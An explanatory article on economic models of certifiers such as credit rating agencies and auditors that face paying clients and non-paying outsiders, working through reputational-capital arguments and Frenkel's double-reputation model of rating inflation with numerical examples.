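# Double-reputation models of certifiers who serve both paying clients and outsiders

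## Who pays a certifier, who relies on it, and what reputation means in a model

Double-reputation models are economic models of certifiers. A certifier is anyone who judges a product so that others can rely on the verdict, such as a credit rating agency, an auditor or an organisation that tests AI systems. Its clients, whose products it judges, usually pay its fee. Outsiders, such as investors, regulators and the public, rely on the verdict without paying for it. Clients tend to want leniency and outsiders want accuracy, so a certifier would do best if clients thought it lenient while outsiders thought it credible. Economists call that combination a double reputation. They use the models to study how such a certifier behaves, and whether caring about its reputation makes its verdicts better or worse.

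### Why a seller needs a third party

Certifiers are useful because sellers know things that buyers don't. In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013), a product is either good or bad, and only its owner knows which. Buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0. Owners of bad products will sell at any price. Owners of good products value keeping them by different amounts, and each sells only if the price is at least that amount.

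Suppose 40 owners in 100 have good products, and the value they get from keeping them is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.5, half of the owners of good products sell. The market then holds 20 good products and 60 bad ones, so the average product is worth 0.25 and nobody will pay 0.5. At a price of 0.25, only 10 good products are for sale with the 60 bad ones, and the average value drops to about 0.14. At any price, enough owners of good products refuse to sell that the average product is worth less than the price, and this adverse selection stops trade.

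If a certifier passes every good product and catches nine in ten bad ones, and everyone applies, only 6 of the 60 bad products get through. At a price of 0.85, 34 good owners sell, so 34 of the 40 certified products for sale are good and the average product is worth exactly 0.85. Trade is possible again, leaving aside the certifier's fee.

The six bad owners the certifier missed each sold a worthless product for 0.85, so every bad owner would like a more lenient certifier. But if the certifier caught only half of the bad products, and buyers knew it, the price would be 0.25 by the same arithmetic. A bad seller therefore gains most from leniency while buyers still believe that the certifier is strict.

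### Why outsiders rarely pay

Buyers gain a great deal from the verdict in this example, but information is hard to sell to them. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, trace this point to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that a buyer cannot easily judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no reason to pay after seeing it. There is also a free-rider problem, because investors who never subscribed can get a rating from those who did or infer it from the bond's price.

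John Moody started the first bond-rating agency in 1909, and rating agencies originally earned their money from investors' subscriptions. According to *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), they switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, partly because fast photocopiers had made it easy for non-subscribers to read the rating books for free. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, the issuer typically pays one fee for an assessment and another if it wants the rating published. Jeon and Lovo put the usual price for a new long-term corporate bond at 0.04 to 0.05 percent of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue.

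Investors get credit ratings for free. Moody's (2005) told the US Senate that it put its ratings on its website at no charge. It rated $6.6 trillion of debt in 2025, according to its *4Q25 Prepared Remarks*. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that a favourable rating directly lowers an issuer's borrowing costs, so the issuers who pay for ratings do not necessarily want the accuracy that investors want.

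Returning to investor-paid ratings would not necessarily be better. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) concludes that investor-pays is efficient if it can overcome free-riding, and otherwise yields too little information. In the same model, issuer-pays is efficient if it can force disclosure, and otherwise issuers distort what the market sees. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models direct competition between the two kinds of agency. The investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings, but free-riding helps stop them from taking over the market. Sangiorgi and Spatt add that an agency selling information to investors wants market prices to reveal as little of it as possible, because it can't sell what prices already reveal.

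Rating agencies give some ratings only to the issuer or to a few third parties, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission calls these "private ratings". Callahan (2025), in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*, reports that agencies are issuing more of them as lending outside the public bond markets expands. Most outsiders cannot compare a private rating with what later happens to the debt, so they have little basis for judging the agency's work.

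Companies also pay the auditors who examine their accounts, while shareholders and lenders read the auditors' opinions for free. But Sangiorgi and Spatt note that auditors confirm what has already happened, which leaves less room for honest disagreement than forecasting default does. Auditors also face independence rules and legal liability, whereas American rating agencies have enjoyed the free-speech protection given to journalists' opinions. Auditors therefore have more reasons besides reputation to be careful than rating agencies do.

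On the "regulatory licence" view, which Jeon and Lovo credit to the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, outsiders' trust matters much less. Banks and insurers often face rules that treat highly rated bonds more favourably. On this view, issuers buy ratings to get that treatment for their investors, and will keep buying them even if nobody believes the ratings. Jeon and Lovo think both this view and the reputational one contain some truth. They point out that the major agencies stayed very powerful after the 2008 financial crisis had destroyed much of their standing.

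### Reputation as a belief about type

In these models, a certifier's reputation is the probability that other people assign to its being of a given type. The type can be honesty or skill. In Bouvard and Levy's model it is skill, and the certifier doesn't know whether its own technology is the more precise or the less precise kind. People revise the probability by Bayes' rule as they watch what the certifier does.

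Suppose that outsiders think a certifier is equally likely to be honest or lenient. An honest certifier makes mistakes and passes 20% of bad products, while a lenient one passes 80%. The certifier passes a product, and the product later fails, which reveals that it was bad all along. The probability that the certifier is honest is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

One failure has cut the certifier's reputation from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second would cut it to about 0.06. If the certifier had instead rejected the bad product, its reputation would have risen to 0.8. If both types of certifier always pass good products, outsiders learn nothing about the certifier from those products, because people learn about a certifier only from conduct in which the types differ.

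Clients and outsiders make these revisions at different times. Becker and Milbourn observe that defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so outsiders get slow and imprecise feedback. An owner who knows that a product is bad, and watches the certifier pass it, can do the calculation immediately and put the chance of leniency at 0.8, while outsiders know only that the product passed. The client's belief is the certifier's private reputation, and the outsiders' belief is its public reputation. Frenkel's model of rating agencies depends on the difference between the two.

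The example leaves out the hardest part of a full model because it takes the 20% and the 80% as given. A certifier that cares about the future chooses how often to pass bad products, knowing how observers will react. Observers interpret a pass based on what they expect each type of certifier to do. A solution, or equilibrium, is a set of choices and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

### One message heard by two audiences

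The study of speakers with two audiences is older than the literature on ratings. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A listener should believe such a claim only if the speaker has no reason to lie. For example, a firm always wants its bond rater to think it is healthy, so the rater learns nothing when the firm merely says that it is.

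In their model a speaker knows which of two states the world is in, and each of two listeners acts on what she believes. Let v₁ and v₂ be the speaker's gain, in state 1 and state 2, when the first listener believes the truth instead of the lie. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same for the second listener. A negative number means that the speaker would rather deceive her. Honest talk in private with the first listener is possible only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and likewise for the second listener and the w's. In public the speaker cannot tell the listeners different things, so only the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ matter. These are the five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish, with numbers chosen to illustrate them:

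| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Where honest talk is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | In private with the first listener, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | In public only |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | In private with the first listener only |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | Nowhere |

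Their example of mutual discipline is a firm that talks to a bond rater and a trade union. The firm wants the rater to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor. Neither would believe the firm in private, but when both are listening, its opposing incentives to mislead them may cancel out. Their example of subversion is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the subject will read it.

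A second audience can make a speaker more or less honest, depending on the size of the stakes with each audience. Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker with reason to be honest to each listener in private also has reason to be honest in public, but that result seems to depend on there being only two states. McLean's (2008) master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows the speaker three possible types and finds cases where information flows in private but nothing said in public is credible. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, gives the basic idea some experimental support. In their laboratory version of the game, adding a listener changed how the speaker and the original listener communicated.

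Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, had already studied a costlier kind of message. In their model, a firm raises money through a financing contract whose terms are visible to both its investors and a competitor. If the terms show investors that the firm has excellent prospects, the competitor might also learn that the firm's market is worth entering. They find that all the reasonable equilibria are often pooling equilibria, in which strong and weak firms choose the same contract and nobody learns anything from it.

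A published rating resembles the public message in these papers, since the client and outsiders see the same grade. But the certifier also deals with the client in private, and the client knows more about the product than outsiders do. The same grade can therefore look like sound judgement to an investor and like a favour to the issuer. The early papers don't cover what happens when the client comes back with another product, and Farrell and Gibbons explicitly set reputation aside.

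### The two reputations at Moody's

Bouvard and Levy illustrate the conflict by quoting two former executives of Moody's. Thomas McGuire, once an executive vice-president, said in 1995 that the agency's main motive was "preserving our track record", which he called its "bread and butter". Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president, told McClatchy Newspapers in 2009 that management had set out to replace a culture of getting the rating right with one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'". He said the new culture was "consistently less likely to assign a rating that was tougher than our competitors".

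Froeba gave a longer account in *Testimony of Mark Froeba* (2010), his statement to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. He said that when he joined Moody's in 1997, analysts most feared contributing to a wrong rating and damaging the agency's reputation for accuracy, but by the time he left in 2007, they most feared losing market share or upsetting a client. He described meetings at which managers invited investment banks to name the Moody's staff they found difficult, and he said the banks learned they could ask for a particularly "flexible" analyst on all their deals.

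Froeba's account is one man's recollection, and Moody's rejected the allegations. In the Miami Herald's *How Moody's sold ratings and sold out investors*, a spokesman said that the agency had "rigorous standards" to protect its ratings from commercial considerations. Froeba also appears to describe one reputation replacing another, whereas a double reputation requires both at once. But in 2005 Moody's was still telling the Senate that its integrity and track record had earned it the trust of markets worldwide. If Froeba is right about what the banks were learning in those years, investors trusted the agency for its accuracy while its clients knew it to be accommodating, and investors could not see the meetings where clients learned this.

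Economists disagree about how a certifier resolves this conflict. Some argue that outsiders' trust keeps it honest, because clients will not pay for a verdict that nobody believes. In Frenkel's model, the certifier's private reputation among its clients can outweigh outsiders' trust. Repeat clients learn how lenient the certifier is, and it inflates its ratings to keep their business. Bouvard and Levy conclude that reputation can make a certifier more careful when it has a poor name for accuracy and less careful when it has a very good one.

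## The case that outsiders' trust keeps certifiers honest

A client pays for a favourable verdict because outsiders act on it. In the example of the 100 owners, certified products sold for 0.85 when buyers knew the certifier was strict, but for 0.25 when they knew it was lenient. If the certifier passed everything, buyers would learn nothing from its approval and no owner would pay for it. So a certifier that gives false verdicts to please its clients lowers the value of the approval they pay for. This holds even if no client cares about accuracy, because every client needs outsiders to believe the verdict.

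Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, calls the view that outsiders' trust keeps certifiers honest the "reputational-capital" view and describes it as dominant among legal scholars and policymakers. Reputational capital is the value of the future business that a certifier gets because outsiders trust it. The rating agencies make the same argument. Standard & Poor's told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002 that the continuing value of its ratings business offset any short-run incentive to inflate ratings (Lo 2012, *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*).

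### An auditor's other clients

The classic version of the argument is about auditors. An auditor spends a lot in its first year learning how a client's business works, and a replacement would have to do the same. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than its later audits cost. Economists call this surplus a client-specific quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client leaves, which gives the client some power over the auditor.

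In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) argued that an auditor with many clients can resist one client's pressure to help it cheat, because the auditor may lose the others if outsiders find out. The surplus from those other clients works like a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught.

Suppose that an auditor has N clients, all worth the same to it, and one threatens to leave unless the auditor overlooks a false figure. If the auditor refuses, it keeps N − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all N unless the truth comes out, in which case it loses every one. With a probability p of exposure, agreeing leaves it with N(1 − p) clients on average. Refusing is better when

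N − 1 > N(1 − p), or p > 1/N.

An auditor with five clients will refuse only if the chance of exposure is above 20%, while one with 100 clients will refuse if it is above 1%. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms have more reason to be independent and that outsiders can treat a firm's size as a rough sign of its quality.

Having many clients matters only because each one then brings in a small share of the total surplus. If a single client brings in 40% of the surplus, the chance of exposure has to be above 40% to keep the firm honest, however many other clients there are. The argument also treats the firm as one decision-maker, but even in a very large firm, a partner whose pay comes mostly from one client may face the same temptations as a very small firm.

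### When honesty pays

A similar calculation works for any certifier. Suppose that it makes a profit of F each year while outsiders trust it, and that it values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where δ is less than 1. Its future profits are worth δF + δ²F + δ³F and so on, which adds up to δF/(1 − δ). A client now offers it an extra gain of G for a false verdict. With probability p outsiders find out, and the certifier loses all its future business. Honesty pays when

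p × δF/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

A certifier stays honest only if the discounted value of its future business, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is at least as large as today's gain from a false verdict. Jeon and Lovo similarly write that certification works only if the certifier's reputational capital exceeds the gain from certifying falsely.

A certifier with a yearly profit of $2 million and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 has future business worth 0.9 × $2 million / 0.1 = $18 million. If a client offers it $1 million for a false verdict and the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $1.8 million, so the certifier refuses. The table shows how easily the certifier's decision changes.

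| Case | Future business at risk | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Is the $1 million worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $18 million | 10% | $1.8 million | No |
| Lies are harder to detect | $18 million | 5% | $0.9 million | Yes |
| Exposure takes seven years | $8.6 million | 10% | $0.86 million | Yes |
| Half of the business survives exposure | $9 million | 10% | $0.9 million | Yes |

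Lies about complex products are harder to detect, because a poor result is easier to blame on bad luck. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, ratings are more inflated for more complex assets. Delayed detection is a particular problem for credit ratings, because defaults take a long time to occur.

Exposure also requires a record of what the certifier did. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a firm that may be honest or opportunistic and that, if opportunistic, can easily erase its records. An opportunistic firm still has a reason to build a good reputation, but if it operates for long enough, its overall payoff is close to the minimum it could guarantee itself anyway. Even a small proportion of opportunistic firms can eliminate the benefit of building a reputation.

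The profits at stake also change over time. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of an agency's reputation depends on its fee income, the risk of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. They find that ratings are less accurate in booms. The formula suggests that this is because a boom brings plenty of fees today and few defaults to expose a bad rating.

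### Whether it matters that issuers pay

The last row of the table describes a certifier that clients still need after outsiders stop believing it. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, think this kind of demand is a more likely cause of distorted ratings than having issuers pay for them. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments of credit risk, whoever pays. Some distortion remains because buyers can hide the ratings they bought, but Cole and Cooley put more blame on regulators' reliance on ratings and on rules that base a bank's required capital on the riskiness of its assets. They call much of the regulatory concern about issuers paying a distraction.

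Their explanation is close to the regulatory-licence view. Jeon and Lovo add that an agency has less reason to collect good information when regulation guarantees its ratings a value. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 told American federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations. This should have made outsiders' trust matter more, but Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that the Act doesn't cover state and local governments, or international regulators directly. Private contracts and investment guidelines also refer to ratings.

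Cole and Cooley are right that a conflict of interest need not lead to false ratings. If the business at risk is large enough, the certifier turns the client down. However, issuer-pays is a large part of why the client has $1 million to offer, so it matters whenever that offer is close to the value of the business at risk.

An agency can also take steps to earn investors' trust. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) model agencies that publish unsolicited ratings, which no issuer has ordered. By publishing an unfavourable one, an agency shows investors that it can resist the temptation to inflate ratings. It also warns issuers what may happen if they refuse to buy a rating, which lets it charge more. As Jeon and Lovo describe the model, the agency first builds its reputation and then uses it to sell high ratings to any issuer willing to pay.

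Even without pressure from clients, an agency that wants to look accurate doesn't always report what it finds. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which an agency is unsure of its own information. If nearly everyone expects a project to succeed, the agency ignores any warning signs it finds and gives the rating that will probably turn out right. In Jeon and Lovo's own model, a patient monopolist can commit to truthful ratings, but a new agency that must build a reputation by a deadline cannot do so credibly. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) reaches a similarly mixed result for long-lived players, such as firms, that announce what they will do and may or may not keep their word. They can do well from a reputation for honesty if the other side is unsure which actions are open to them, but may do poorly if the other side knows.

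### How trust builds up and collapses

In the simple formula, the certifier's profit stays the same until someone exposes the certifier. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) lets investors' trust change with each rating. The paper was meant to test the agencies' claim that inflating ratings would be too dangerous because their reputation was at stake.

Lo restates their model, which has a single agency, and lets the agency set its own fee. It works like this:

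1. In each period, a new firm seeks money for a project. The firm and the agency know whether the project is good, while investors know only what share of projects are good.
2. The agency is either honest or opportunistic. An honest agency always reports the truth, and an opportunistic one gives whichever rating pays best over time. The agency's reputation is therefore for honesty, not skill.
3. The agency gives the project a good or a bad rating. Investors finance it only if the rating is good, and the agency collects its fee only if they do.
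4. Investors learn the quality of any project they finance. If the agency passed a bad one, they know that it lied, and its reputation drops to zero. If it gave a bad rating, its reputation rises, because an opportunistic agency might have passed the project.

An agency with no reputation is worth nothing in this model. Investors expect it to pass every project, so they ignore its good ratings and finance nothing.

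When the agency sees a bad project, it must choose between today's fee and all its future income. Since investors always discover a lie, the chance of exposure is 1, which should make honesty as attractive as possible. But an honest agency earns a fee only when a good project comes along. Let λ be the share of good projects, and let the fee be 1 when investors fully trust the rating. An agency that never lies earns λ per period on average, so its future income is worth δλ/(1 − δ). It will always be honest if this is at least 1, which is the same as

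δ(1 + λ) ≥ 1.

If 40% of projects are good and δ is below 0.71, an opportunistic agency passes bad projects at least some of the time, whatever its reputation.

Suppose that δ is only 0.6, perhaps because this line of business may soon dry up. Suppose also that a good rating is worth 2π − 1 to a firm, where π is the probability investors then assign to the project being good. The rating is worth 1 if investors are certain and nothing if they think the odds are even. Solving the model for an agency that starts with a reputation of 0.5, and rejects each bad project it meets, gives these figures:

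| Reputation | Fee for a good rating | Chance that an opportunistic agency passes a bad project | Reputation after a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.68 |
| 0.68 | 0.55 | 61% | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 76% | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | 0.88 | 100% | 1.00 |

With a reputation of 0.5, the agency can charge only 0.43 for a good rating. Even an opportunistic agency sometimes turns down a bad project, because doing so raises its reputation and future fees. As its reputation improves, the fee grows and the agency has less trust left to gain, so above a reputation of about 0.92, an opportunistic agency gives every bad project a good rating. Investors understand this, but they still value its ratings because they think it is probably honest.

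Only about 4% of opportunistic agencies would reject three bad projects in a row and reach a reputation of 0.96. Those that do will lie about the next bad project and lose their reputation. Trust therefore builds up through a series of tough ratings and collapses when investors discover a false one. An exposed agency never recovers in the model, so trust can build up again only with a new agency.

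Mathis and colleagues conclude that reputation is enough to discipline an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

Suppose the agency in the example also earns y per period from rating ordinary corporate bonds, and would lose that business too if investors caught it lying about a complex product. With a δ of 0.6, the future income of an honest agency is now worth 1.5 × (0.4 + y). This reaches 1 when y is about 0.27, so the agency stays honest if at least 40% of its income comes from ordinary bonds. The bond business plays the same role as the other clients in DeAngelo's argument.

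Lying is less risky in practice than in the model. The model assumes that investors discover every lie immediately, but real defaults take longer. It also assumes that the agency knows the quality of every project, so one failure proves that it lied, whereas real investors must allow for honest mistakes. Mathis and colleagues do offer some support for their prediction, reporting that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the preceding eight years, other things being equal.

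### Products that nobody has rated before

Many of the complex products were also new. In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans, such as mortgages, to a separate company, which sells investors claims on the income. The claims come in layers called tranches. Losses hit the junior tranches first, so the senior ones are safer and get higher ratings. Such securities had existed since the 1980s, but according to Hunt those based on subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) became important only in the 2000s.

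Hunt argues that reputation does little to discipline an agency when it rates a new kind of product. The agency has no reputation to lose for rating something it has never rated, so it may find it profitable to issue ratings it knows will be poor. Investors can still rationally use all ratings of new products, even knowing that some are bad, if the ratings are good enough on average.

Poor ratings in one market could put an agency's whole business at risk, because investors who lose money on its mortgage ratings may stop trusting its corporate ratings. Hunt answers that an agency will still issue poor ratings if the new market is big enough. Suppose that a failure in the new market would cause the certifier with an existing business worth $18 million to lose a fifth of that, or $3.6 million. Any profit above $3.6 million from the new product would then make the poor ratings worthwhile, even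 if exposure were certain. The market for structured products was very big. Jeon and Lovo cite an estimate that these securities made up more than $11 trillion of outstanding American bond debt by December 2008.

The result of Mathis and colleagues also depends on how far the damage spreads. In the example above, the agency needed 40% of its income to come from ordinary bonds, assuming it would lose all of that income if caught. If it would lose only half, it would need twice as much income from ordinary bonds, or about 57% of its new total. An agency with a large, secure business elsewhere may be no more careful with new products than one with no other business.

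Hunt assumes that the agency knows whether it can rate the new product well. If it wrongly thinks that it can, fear for its reputation won't stop it, because it doesn't expect to fail. The evidence from the crisis often doesn't show whether an agency knew its ratings were unreliable or was mistaken about them. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's rating model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and would have broken down if prices fell by 2%. Fitch may have chosen that assumption to win business, or it may have believed it.

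Hunt proposes making agencies give up their profits from new-product ratings that turn out to be poor, unless they disclosed the poor quality at the time. This reduces the gain from a bad rating instead of relying on the loss of future business. Someone would have to judge the quality of ratings after the fact, which could be difficult. But Hunt points out that reputation can't work without such judgements either, so those who trust in reputational capital already assume that outsiders can make them.

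## The case that private reputation with clients wins: Frenkel's model

The argument in favour of reputational capital assumes that everyone judges a certifier from the same evidence. But a client often knows more about its own product than outsiders do, so it can tell when a favourable verdict is undeserved. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, builds a model of rating agencies on this difference in knowledge. He shows that when a market has few issuers, an agency may inflate ratings to gain a double reputation, seeming credible to investors and lenient to issuers.

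In the model by Mathis and colleagues, inflating a rating can only damage an agency's reputation, but in Frenkel's model it also builds a private reputation with the issuer, who learns that the agency is lenient. An agency that wants the issuer's next deal therefore has a reason to inflate the current rating, so caring about the future can make it less honest.

### What each side knows

The model has a rating agency, issuers selling assets, and investors who may buy them. Each issuer knows the quality of its own asset, but investors don't. Jeon and Lovo, who describe a 2011 version of the model, group it with others in which the agency cannot commit in advance to a rating policy. Such an agency gathers information about an asset, then publishes whichever rating will earn it the most from then on.

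In Frenkel's model, as in the one by Mathis and colleagues, the agency is either opportunistic or committed to a fixed policy whatever it earns. The committed type always tells the truth in the model by Mathis and colleagues, but according to Jeon and Lovo, it favours high ratings in Frenkel's. An opportunistic agency can therefore gain if issuers think it is the committed type, but would lose if investors thought so.

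Issuers and investors see the same published rating. Earlier models of reputation and cheap talk, such as Morris's (2001) model of an adviser, have a single audience, and Frenkel extends them to two. Farrell and Gibbons had already studied two audiences, but in their model neither listener knows the truth beforehand, whereas an issuer knows whether its asset is good. The issuer therefore learns nothing about the asset from the rating, but may learn a lot about the agency.

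Sangiorgi and Spatt also attribute double reputation to this gap in information, which they write can give an agency reason to build a tough reputation with investors and a lenient one with issuers. If investors knew as much about the asset as the issuer does, they would spot an undeserved rating just as quickly, and the agency could not maintain two different reputations.

### How one rating produces two beliefs

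The numbers in this example are an illustration and not Frenkel's own. To keep the arithmetic simple, the committed type is honest, as in the model by Mathis and colleagues. Suppose that:

- The agency is honest with probability 0.6 and opportunistic with probability 0.4.
- 70% of assets are good. Good assets default 5% of the time, and bad ones 30%.
- An honest agency rates every asset correctly.
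- An opportunistic agency gives a good rating to every good asset and to half of the bad ones.

An issuer brings a bad asset to a rating agency and receives a good rating. An honest agency would never give a bad asset a good rating, so the issuer's belief that the agency is honest falls from 0.6 to 0.

Investors can't draw this conclusion because they don't know that the asset is bad. They do know that an honest agency gives good ratings to 70% of assets and an opportunistic one to 85%. When they see the good rating, their belief that the agency is honest becomes

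(0.6 × 0.70) / (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.42 / 0.76 ≈ 0.55.

They then wait to see whether the asset defaults. With an honest agency, an asset has a 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 chance of getting a good rating and not defaulting. With an opportunistic agency, the chance is 0.665 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.77, because 15% of assets are bad ones with good ratings. If the asset doesn't default, investors' belief is

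(0.6 × 0.665) / (0.6 × 0.665 + 0.4 × 0.77) ≈ 0.56.

The chance of a good rating followed by a default is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 with an honest agency, and 0.035 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.08 with an opportunistic one. If the asset defaults, investors' belief is

(0.6 × 0.035) / (0.6 × 0.035 + 0.4 × 0.08) ≈ 0.40.

Bad assets avoid default 70% of the time, so an inflated rating usually leaves investors' belief at 0.56, close to where it started. Even a default lowers it only to 0.40, because good assets sometimes default too. The table shows what each side believes after every combination of asset and rating.

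| Asset and rating | Issuer's belief that the agency is honest | Investors' belief if there is no default | Investors' belief if there is a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad asset, good rating | 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Good asset, good rating | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Bad asset, bad rating | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The issuer and investors agree after a bad rating. Only bad assets get bad ratings in this example, so investors learn from the rating what the issuer already knew. They disagree after a good rating, because investors are somewhat suspicious of it even when it is correct.

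The issuer would be less certain that the agency was dishonest if honest agencies also made mistakes. If an honest agency accidentally passed one in ten bad assets, an inflated rating would reduce the issuer's belief that the agency is honest to 0.23 instead of 0.

The issuer also learns more slowly if the committed type favours high ratings, as it does in Frenkel's model. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the agency is committed to leniency and passes 90% of bad assets. Otherwise it is opportunistic and passes half of them. One inflated rating raises the issuer's belief that the agency is committed to leniency from 40% to only 55%, because an opportunistic agency might have given the same rating. After three inflated ratings, the issuer's belief is 80%. Investors who have seen the same three good ratings, and no defaults, put the probability at 48%. With these numbers, the agency needs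 several deals with the same issuer to build a strong private reputation.

### Why the agency wants its client to know

An issuer with more assets to sell will want to know how the agency is likely to treat the next bad one. In the first example, an issuer that has never dealt with the agency expects it to pass a bad asset with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. That probability rises to 50% if the agency has given the issuer an inflated rating, and falls to 12.5% if it has turned down one of the issuer's bad assets. If issuers can choose among agencies, the one that inflated the rating is more likely to get the next deal.

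Jeon and Lovo write that a private reputation for laxity can attract more issuers without harming the agency's public reputation. In the example, an inflated rating does harm the public reputation somewhat, reducing investors' belief from 0.60 to 0.51 on average, but this drop is small compared with the change in the issuer's belief.

If the agency had only one reputation, it would have to compromise between accurate and inflated ratings. Jeon and Lovo explain that when investors have little faith in an agency, its ratings don't affect demand for the asset, so issuers gain little from them and the agency benefits from becoming more accurate. But if an agency seems too strict, issuers with poor assets stay away, and it benefits from becoming known for inflating some ratings. With a double reputation, the agency can attract those issuers while investors continue to trust its ratings.

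One of Jeon and Lovo's conditions for truthful ratings is that informed issuers must not already think too highly of the agency's honesty. An issuer that is 95% sure the agency is honest expects a bad asset to pass only 2.5% of the time, and one inflated rating raises this to 50%. If the issuer had been only 20% sure, it would already have expected 40%, so the same rating would raise its expectation much less. An agency therefore gains the most private reputation from an inflated rating when its clients think it is strict.

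The agency and the issuer don't have to discuss a favour, because the issuer can tell how the agency behaves from the undeserved rating alone. This could make the practice hard for a regulator to prove, since there may be no agreement to find and a single inflated rating can look like an honest mistake.

### Why the number of issuers matters

DeAngelo gave one reason why a certifier with few clients is easier to influence, and Frenkel's model adds another. The issuer that receives an inflated rating learns the most from it, and this knowledge helps the agency only if the issuer comes back.

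Suppose that 100 issuers sell one asset each. An opportunistic agency in the first example inflates 15 of the ratings, and those 15 issuers discover that it is lenient, but they have nothing else to sell. Future issuers know only what investors know, so the agency has risked its public reputation and gained no business in return.

Now suppose that five issuers sell 20 assets each. Each issuer has a 96% chance of receiving at least one inflated rating, and on average it gets the first after about seven assets. It can then use that experience to choose who rates the rest. The agency has inflated the same number of ratings as before, but these issuers can reward it with more business.

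Investors also learn about the agency, because they see all 100 ratings. If they know that 70% of assets are good, an agency that passes 85% of them will look suspicious. At the average rate of learning in this example, investors' belief that an opportunistic agency is honest would drop from 0.6 to 0.1 after they saw about 35 ratings and their outcomes. A double reputation might not last long in such a market.

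But investors may not know how many assets are good, especially if the product is new. An honest agency would also have a pass rate of 85% if 85% of assets were good, so investors would have to rely on defaults, which affect 5% of an honest agency's well-rated assets and about 9.4% of an opportunistic agency's. They would need roughly 160 well-rated assets with known outcomes, which might take years, before their belief that the agency is honest fell to 0.1, whereas an issuer can tell that the agency is opportunistic from one bad asset with a good rating.

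The number of issuers can also be misleading, because the same few banks may bring deals to the agency for many different companies. In Froeba's account of Moody's, investment banks learned which analysts were flexible. A company that sells only one security could therefore benefit from what its bank learned on earlier deals. Private reputation depends on how many separate parties remember the agency's conduct and influence which agency gets the next deal.

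### What leniency is worth once investors expect it

The main objection to Frenkel's argument comes from the reputational-capital view. If investors realise that the agency is lenient, a good rating stops raising an asset's price, and the agency's private reputation becomes worthless.

To see how strong this objection is, suppose that each asset in the first example pays $100, or nothing if it defaults. Ignoring interest, a good asset is worth $95 and a bad one $70. An unrated asset is worth the average, $87.50. The table shows how much a good rating adds to that price.

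| What investors believe | Chance that a well-rated asset is good | Price of a well-rated asset | Gain over an unrated asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with probability 0.60 | 92% | $93.03 | $5.53 |
| Honest with probability 0.56 | 91% | $92.87 | $5.37 |
| Honest with probability 0.40 | 89% | $92.14 | $4.64 |
| Certainly opportunistic, and passes half of bad assets | 82% | $90.59 | $3.09 |
| Certainly opportunistic, and passes every asset | 70% | $87.50 | $0 |

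The objection holds in the extreme case in the last row, but a rating loses value gradually before that point. After a default, a good rating still adds $4.64 to the price. Even if investors are certain that the agency is opportunistic, a good rating adds $3.09, as long as they expect the agency to keep rejecting half of the bad assets. A client can therefore want a rating from an agency it knows is lenient.

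Investors' doubts also give the agency room to be lenient. Suppose they still think it is honest with probability 0.6, but expect an opportunistic agency to pass every asset. A good rating would then add $3.84, so an opportunistic agency could pass everything and still sell valuable ratings, because investors think it might be honest. It can do this only while they hold that belief, which they can revise after each rating and default.

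Issuers have little reason to tell investors that a rating is inflated, because they would be admitting that their own asset is bad and would get a lower price for it. Employees and rival agencies have more reason to speak, but investors may not hear from them in time. Froeba, for example, testified only after the crisis.

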